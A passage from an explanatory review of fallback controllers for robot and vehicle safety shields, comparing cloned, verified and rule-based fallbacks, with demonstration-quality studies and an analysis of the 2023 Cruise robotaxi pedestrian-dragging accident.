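Suppose that drivers are travelling at 20 m/s, 25 m from an obstacle. Half of them brake at 8 m/s² and stop in time, while the other half, who are less skilled, brake at 6 m/s². A clone trained on squared error brakes at 7 m/s² and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. A mixture model keeps the two behaviours separate, but it would still choose the weaker braking half the time and hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

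*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the robomimic datasets, is the best-known comparison of one demonstrator with several. An experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by remote control. Six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced) recorded 50 each. The table shows success rates for clones with and without memory of earlier states, using the best version from each training run.

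| Task | No memory, one operator | No memory, six operators | Memory, one operator | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 95% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Placing a square nut on a rod | 79% | 53% | 84% | 78% |
| Handing over a hammer between two arms | 17% | 11% | 71% | 65% |

The six operators supplied 50% more demonstrations, but the clones did no better on any of these tasks and usually did worse. This comparison changes both skill and variety, but Mandlekar and colleagues also trained clones on each pair of operators separately. On the square nut task, a clone without memory succeeded 59% of the time when trained on the experienced pair's 100 demonstrations. Adding 100 from the inexperienced pair lowered this to 47%. For a clone with memory, the same addition raised success from 66% to 73%, so weaker demonstrations can still contain useful information.

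### Compatible demonstrations

Good demonstrators can also get in each other's way. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, measured whether new demonstrations fit those a clone has already learned from. They trained five networks on one operator's data and scored each new action as

M = 1 − min((predicted action − new action)²/λ, 1)

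if the five predictions were close together, and as M = 1 otherwise. A low score means that the new operator did something unexpected in a familiar state. In unfamiliar states, any action is acceptable.

On the square nut task, a clone trained on 50 demonstrations from the first operator succeeded 39% of the time. Adding 50 demonstrations from the most compatible operator raised this to 54%, while adding 50 from the least compatible lowered it to 27%. Removing low-scoring actions raised these rates to 61% and 37%, so filtering the least compatible operator's data nearly restored the original success rate.

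Gandhi and colleagues also had people teach a real robot arm to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The first operator always tilted the pan forward, and the resulting clone succeeded 60% of the time. Four other people then recorded five demonstrations each, and some tilted the pan sideways. After retraining with these demonstrations, average success fell to 30%. In one failure, the robot moved both sideways and forward. When the same four people saw examples and received live feedback on compatibility, their demonstrations raised success to 85%. Everyone recorded without feedback first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

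Using a model with several peaks did not make up for incompatible data. On a similar task with a round nut, a two-part mixture model trained on the first operator's data and ten demonstrations from the least compatible operator succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary networks.

### One person, three control devices

The equipment used to record demonstrations can also make them inconsistent. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025), one person demonstrated three tasks by guiding the arm by hand, moving a virtual-reality controller, and using a spacemouse (a kind of joystick), recording 100 demonstrations per task with each method. On two of the tasks, opening a drawer and flipping a glass, hand guiding gave the most consistent actions and the most successful clones.

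Hand guiding did worse than the other methods when the robot had to press down on a sanitizer pump. It records only positions, so the robot must replay the movement to work out the commands. Contact forces disturbed the replay, and the researchers' correction made the commands jerky. Freeing a jammed plug also involves strong contact forces, so without a force sensor, hand guiding may be a poor way to record that recovery.

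Somewhat inconsistent demonstrations worked better than completely consistent ones. For flipping a glass, 100 demonstrations that combined hand guiding with virtual reality gave 75% success, against 70% for hand guiding alone. The difference is one trial in 20, but mixed data also did better on the drawer task. The mixed data covered more varied states, which a fallback needs.

### Filtering by results

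Newer methods judge demonstrations by their effect on the trained robot. *CUPID* (2025) runs the clone, then finds the demonstrations that reduce its success. It does this with influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected the result. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence functions and reports success rates up to 23.2% higher in simulation and 30.0% higher on real robots than filters that compare only states and actions. Some demonstrations are skillful but hard for a robot to copy. In an example from *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), a spoon picked up by the edge of its head can slip out of a robot's gripper.

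These filters optimize task success, but a fallback has to recover from near-failures. If the test runs rarely get into trouble, a demonstration of a rare recovery barely affects their results, and the filter may discard it. *Quality over Quantity* found that a simple use of influence functions tends to select redundant examples that cover few states. A filter for fallback data should score demonstrations by their effect on the catch rate rather than on task success.

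### Information the clone cannot see

Suppose that whenever the drivers had to swerve, another vehicle was beside them, half the time on the left and half on the right. They checked their mirrors and always chose the free side. The clone has only a forward-facing camera, so in its data half the swerves go left and half go right, just as when both sides were safe. A mixture model that reproduces these data perfectly and then keeps to its chosen side hits the other vehicle half the time.

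More recordings from the same camera cannot reveal the difference. The designer has to find out why the drivers chose as they did, then add a sensor or find a response that is safe in both cases, such as braking earlier. Robot demonstrations can have the same problem. A person guiding a robot arm by hand can feel which way a plug is jammed, but a clone that uses only camera images lacks that information.

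### Whose safety margin was adequate?

Experts may also agree on the maneuver but leave different safety margins. For example, three drivers approach an obstacle at 20 m/s and start braking 67 m, 40 m and 27 m away from it. All three stop in time on a dry road, so the recordings do not show which margin is adequate on a wet one.

Close to danger, where shields hand over control, the data come mainly from the boldest experts, so the clone doesn't learn the average margin. At 30 m from the obstacle, the two more careful drivers have already slowed down. Every recording at 20 m/s comes from the driver who brakes last, who is still holding speed, and the clone learns to do the same. On a damp road that limits braking to 7 m/s², a car that brakes immediately at 30 m stops with 1.4 m to spare. If it waits until 27 m, it hits the obstacle at about 4.7 m/s.

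A compatibility filter could make this worse. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the preferences in the first dataset as correct. If the first driver brakes late, the filter would reject a more careful driver's early braking as incompatible. Designers therefore need a standard from outside the recordings, such as a minimum distance under the worst expected braking, so they can keep only the takeovers that meet it.

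### Disagreement as a signal to call a person

Disagreement among experts may itself be useful. If experts acted differently in a state, perhaps the shield should hand control to a person there. This can work only if the clone's outputs show the disagreement.

An ensemble may not reveal that the experts disagree. Five clones trained on the balanced swerving data with squared error would all steer close to 0° and drive into the obstacle. Their predictions would be similar because the spread between them reflects a lack of data, not conflict within it. Gandhi and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the least compatible operator's unexpected actions mostly occurred in familiar states, where the study's five networks made similar predictions.

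Drawing several actions from a diffusion policy seems more promising. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reveals the different actions an expert might choose. Their artificial expert chose equally often among four types of action. They trained three policies on 1,000 examples each and drew 1,000 actions per observation. The policy trained on 1,000 observations with one action each had memorized those actions and produced only one of the four types. The policies trained on 100 observations with ten actions each, or ten observations with 100 actions each, produced much more of the variety.

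With 100,000 examples, one action per observation was enough. Few projects could record that many emergencies, and people can't repeat a real one from exactly the same state. The proposed solution is to ask the expert for several actions in the same state, which works if the expert is a motion planner or if a simulator can reset the scene.

Even an accurate measure of disagreement would be a poor alarm by itself. It would alert a person needlessly when left and right are both safe, and fail to go off when every expert has the same bad habit. In the swerving car, a person would also have only 1.2 seconds to respond.

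Disagreement is more useful before training, when there is time to investigate it. Datres and colleagues group the action sequences that followed similar states and count the groups. On their four artificial tasks, which had 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, the estimates were 2.0, 4.0, 16.0 and 15.9. A designer could use such counts to find where experts split, ask them why, and train the clone on only one side if both were safe. But the method needs measured states, and Datres and colleagues leave datasets with only camera images to future work.

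## How cloned fallbacks compare with formal and rule-based ones

A cloned fallback depends on what its experts did, where they did it and whether they agreed. Verified and rule-based controllers avoid that dependence but have other weaknesses. In this table, "rule-based" means a hand-written rule without a proof, because a rule with a proof counts as a verified controller.

| | Verified controller | Rule-based controller | Cloned fallback |
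|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The system stays safe from every state in a stated set | None | Usually none; at best a limit on average error |
| Assumptions | An accurate model, measurements within known limits, a complete list of unsafe states | The author foresaw the situation | Takeovers resemble the demonstrations |
| States covered | The certified set, often smaller than the true recoverable set | Unknown until somebody tests or analyzes the rule | Mostly states near the demonstrated ones |
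| Interruptions | More frequent if the certified set is small | Less frequent if the rule acts forcefully, since the shield can wait longer | Frequent if the experts acted early and the monitor allows for it |
| Cost to build | Expert modeling and heavy computation, repeated when the system changes | Little for the first version, more for each exception | Recordings of recoveries, then extensive testing |
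| Signs of failure | The real system departs from the model, often without warning | The rule works as written where that does harm | A plausible but wrong action that is hard to explain |

Runtime checks like those in Black-Box Simplex change the first row, because the proof then covers any plan that passes the checks, whether a cloned, formal or rule-based fallback produced it.

### What a formal guarantee leaves out

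A safety proof holds only for the system as modelled. Suppose engineers have proved that a car travelling at 20 m/s won't hit an obstacle if it brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m away, but their model omits a 0.2 s delay before the brakes respond. The car covers 4 m during the delay, so it hits the obstacle at 8 m/s even though the proof contains no mistake.

Engineers can look for such omissions by comparing the model with recordings of the real system and widening its error limits until it accounts for all of them. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this, but like behavior cloning, it covers only what somebody recorded. If no test drive included ice, both the model and the clone may be wrong about ice. The model is easier to repair, though. Once engineers add a delay of up to 0.3 s to it, a new proof covers every speed and distance, whereas a clone might need new examples at many of them.

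The proof also assumes that the shield's estimate of the system's state is accurate to within stated error limits. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Zheng and colleagues therefore want perception components to report "unknown" when their operating conditions no longer hold, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat unreliable output as correct.

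The definition of "unsafe" may also exclude some collisions. Designers often use a weaker standard called legal safety, which doesn't count a collision as a violation if another road user made it inevitable, so people can get hurt even when a shield fully meets the standard.

The guarantee applies only inside the certified set. If another vehicle cuts in and stops 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² cannot prevent a crash. Braking is still worthwhile because it reduces the impact speed to 12.6 m/s, but the proof does not cover such cases, so designers have to choose a separate response for them.

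Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, give some evidence of how large these gaps can be. Their shield applies eight fixed checks to each proposed movement, including whether the robot could still stop safely afterwards, and no learned component can override them. The robot still collided with something in 4% of 600 simulated trials. Zhong and colleagues list hazards that the checks would miss, such as a transparent obstacle or a load that lengthens the stopping distance, but they do not break down the simulated collisions by cause.

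### Safe substitutes are not equally useful

Formal methods work very well when the assumptions hold. To compare replacement, masking and projection, Krasowski and colleagues computed one verified safe set for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and random disturbances within known limits, and used it for all three methods. In test flights without a shield, policies from three of the five learning algorithms had violation rates of 94% to 96%, and the shield eliminated these violations.

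With the SAC algorithm, replacement changed 5% of the agent's actions and projection changed 52%. Projection may change more actions because it leaves the system at the edge of the safe set. Masking has no comparable figure.

In the main comparison, replacement meant picking a random action from the verified ones. Krasowski and colleagues also tested a verified controller as the source of the substitute, which comes closer to comparing fallbacks. Both sources were completely safe, but the choice had a large effect on how often the shield intervened:

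| Learning algorithm | Random verified action | Verified controller | Verified controller, with a penalty for interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete actions | 2% | 41% | 1% |
| PPO, continuous actions | 23% | 27% | 8% |
| SAC | 5% | 17% | 4% |
| TD3 | 12% | 5% | 5% |

The controller caused more interventions with three of these algorithms and fewer with the fourth. A small fixed penalty during training mostly removed the problem. A proof that a substitute is safe evidently doesn't predict how well an agent will learn to work with it. Krasowski and colleagues say it is still unclear how much the choice of substitute matters on harder tasks.

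Jin and colleagues suggest that a safe fallback can hinder a task because a fixed controller doesn't take the task into account, and a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can leave a robot oscillating or stuck at the edge of the safe region. Their shield simulates its own future corrections several steps ahead and uses the results to favor safe actions that help with the task.

A clone might have an advantage here, since experts usually recover in a way that lets them keep working. The quadrotor benchmark did not include a cloned fallback. It also used a fairly simple system, and the method for describing the safe set requires too much computation as the number of state variables grows. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning, only a few of which reported physical experiments.

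### The Cruise accident

Rules are the usual alternative when a proof is impractical, but a rule written to reduce risk can cause harm. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street while carrying out a rule-based maneuver meant to reduce risk. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events using the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation and the engineering consultancy Exponent's technical analysis, both published by the taxi's operator, Cruise (2024).

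A human-driven Nissan hit the woman in the next lane and threw her into the taxi's path. The first of the taxi's two emergency responses was to brake, which was correct but late. When the woman entered its lane, she was about 6.5 m ahead and the taxi was moving at 8.2 m/s (18.4 mph). Braking immediately would have avoided her. But the taxi had stopped tracking her reliably after the Nissan hit her, and it sent the brake command about half a second later, in response to an object it had not consistently identified. It hit her at 8.3 m/s and ran over her.

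The taxi's second response was to pull over, a maneuver Cruise had designed to take a car out of active traffic after certain events and bring it to what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, started moving again a twentieth of a second later, and drove another 6 m (20 ft) at up to 3.4 m/s with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

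The Cruise robotaxi's response to a collision depended partly on what it had hit and where on the car the impact was. Its front bumper touched the woman first, but the system recorded a side impact. According to Exponent's analysis, as summarized in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the taxi continued instead of making an emergency stop because it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position.

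A different rule finally stopped the taxi. One front wheel began to spin because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and the system treated this as a fault that required a gradual stop. Without that rule, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 m. Cruise's fault rules had five levels, from finishing the day's work to stopping in the lane, depending on how much driving ability the car had left. This is sensible for a damaged car, but a car in good working order with a person underneath it would rank as fully capable of driving on.

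Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The pull-over rule worked as intended, but its input was false, and a proof that the maneuver never hits another vehicle would not have helped. Koopman also notes that a minimal risk condition is only a stable stopped state, not necessarily the one with the lowest risk available.

The accident does not show that learned systems are better than rules. Cruise's cars used a learned network to predict how people and vehicles would move. The network predicted that the woman would clear the lane in time, which let the taxi keep accelerating while she crossed in front of it.

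### Would a clone have stayed still?

Human experts would probably have known what to do. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". But a clone learns from recordings, and this situation was extremely rare. Cruise said the accident was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles of driving. A clone trained on the fleet's earlier recordings would have had no example of a person trapped under the car.

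A cloned fallback would have been trained on many examples of cars that stopped and then set off again. If the data included minor collisions, it might also have learned that drivers move to the side of the road afterwards, which is usually considerate. It could easily have made the same mistake as the rule, especially if it received the same false report of a side impact.

Developers could stage the situation with a dummy or in a simulator. The action to copy would be simple, since the car only has to stay still, much like the scripted holding in the SAFI study. Recognizing when to stay still is harder. The woman's lower legs were visible to one of the taxi's side cameras throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A clone that used the camera images directly might learn to respond to such a view if the staged examples looked enough like a real incident.

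A better rule would have needed no examples. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by having the taxi wait for remote confirmation before it moved. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. A stationary car on a fast road may cause another crash, so the rule would have to depend on whether the car might have hit a person. That possibility should have been clear in this case, because Cruise's collision system treated every object that was not a vehicle or another large object as a possible person.

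### Planning a whole drive is a different job

Driving benchmarks compare rule-based and imitation-based planners more directly than a single accident can. The best known, nuPlan, puts a planner in control of a simulated car in scenes based on recorded city traffic. A largely rule-based planner called PDM won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It simulates following the center of the lane at several speeds and with small sideways shifts, then picks the option that scores best. Some learned planners predicted human drivers' paths more accurately than PDM but drove much worse. Codevilla and colleagues found the same gap between test error and driving performance. Learned planners have since reached scores similar to PDM's.

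These results are weak evidence about fallbacks. A planner that controls the whole drive can avoid danger by driving slowly, as one of Peng and colleagues' clones did. A fallback can't do this, because it takes over at whatever speed and distance the task policy has left it. Benchmarks of whole drives also reward progress and comfort, which hardly matter during an emergency stop. A planner's rank on nuPlan may therefore not show how well it would work as a fallback.

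### Putting fallbacks in order

A designer does not have to choose only one kind. Zhong and colleagues' robot has four fallbacks, which it tries in order when none of its proposed movements passes the shield:

1. It makes a braking maneuver that engineers have verified in advance.
2. It retraces its recent movements to the last state in which it had an acceptable action.
3. It generates a larger and more varied set of proposals and checks them again. Some of these come from a policy trained by imitation.
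4. It asks a person to take over by remote control.

The robot uses learned behavior only after it has tried to stop, and that behavior must pass the same checks as before. Trying to stop first gives the slower methods time to work. On the robot's own computer, the shield's checks take 14 ms, while a typical decision that uses the learned predictions takes 590 ms, during which a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover almost 12 m.

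Stopping first makes sense only if the robot can safely stay stopped. For a moving car in traffic or an arm pressing on a jammed plug, it may be better to try a learned recovery first, if a check approves it, and stop only as a last resort. AutoAgent0 uses this order. One design in Krasowski and colleagues' survey does too. It first samples actions close to the one the agent proposed and uses a failsafe controller only if none of them is safe.

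The Cruise accident suggests a change to Zhong and colleagues' list. If a robot has just hit a person, the second step, reversing, could be as harmful as pulling over, because it would also move the robot while the person is trapped. The check before that step would help only if the shield had detected the person. After any contact that might involve a person, the fourth step should therefore come before the second, so that a human decides before the robot moves again.

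Zhong and colleagues tested the design on simulated tabletop tasks, running 600 trials of each version. In "learned ranking," a network predicts the risks and progress of each proposed movement, and the robot gives priority to the most promising one.

| Version | Collisions | Robot got stuck | Task success | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 18% | 12% | 54% | 0% |
| One-step collision check | 11% | 14% | 53% | 6% |
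| Full set of checks | 4% | 17% | 55% | 11% |
| Learned ranking, no shield | 9% | 10% | 59% | 0% |
| Full set of checks and learned ranking | 3% | 9% | 62% | 8% |

Stricter checks prevented collisions but left the robot stuck more often. Adding the learned ranking to the full checks almost halved the number of trials in which the robot got stuck, apparently because it chose better among the movements the shield allowed. This supports using fixed checks to determine which movements are permitted and learned predictions to choose among them. The comparison shows little about the fallbacks themselves, because these versions differ in their checks and ranking, and the published figures combine all four steps into one rate.

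Road vehicles can instead divide control by type of action, as Lao Siji does with learned steering and a hand-written speed limit. The rule handles speed, for which a formula exists, but it relies on the network's estimates, so a perception error can make both the steering and the speed limit fail.

### What a fair trial would hold fixed

To find out which kind of fallback is best for a given system, researchers would need to change only the fallback. They would run one task policy under one monitor and save the states where the monitor intervenes. They would then start a clone, a rule and a verified controller from each saved state, with the same sensors and the same limits on braking and steering, and count how often each one reaches safety.

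The task policy should not learn during this first stage. If it did, each fallback would influence what the policy learned and therefore which emergencies came next. A second stage could allow learning, to measure how often each version of the shield interrupts the agent and how many accidents happen overall.

The result could depend on the choice of monitor, which sets the handover distance. The clone that learned only gentle braking would fail every trial if the handover came at 25 m. At 67 m it would do as well as the hard-braking rule, but the fallback would take over from the agent much earlier. Researchers should therefore repeat the trial at several handover distances and report each result.

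Comparing fallbacks would also require many saved states. If one fallback succeeds from 97% of them and another from 95%, a test with 200 states would produce about six failures for the first and ten for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting a real difference of that size reliably would take roughly 1,500 states, or somewhat fewer if both fallbacks tend to fail from the same states.

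No published study appears to have compared cloned, formal and rule-based fallbacks under the same fixed task policy. SafeExplorer came close by testing three fallbacks, but all three were trained with reinforcement learning. Failure-Aware RL compared a partly cloned fallback with a planner, but the task policies kept learning during the comparison, so the two fallbacks may have faced different emergencies. Krasowski and colleagues used the same verified set for both kinds of substitute, but they trained a separate task policy with each and did not test a clone.
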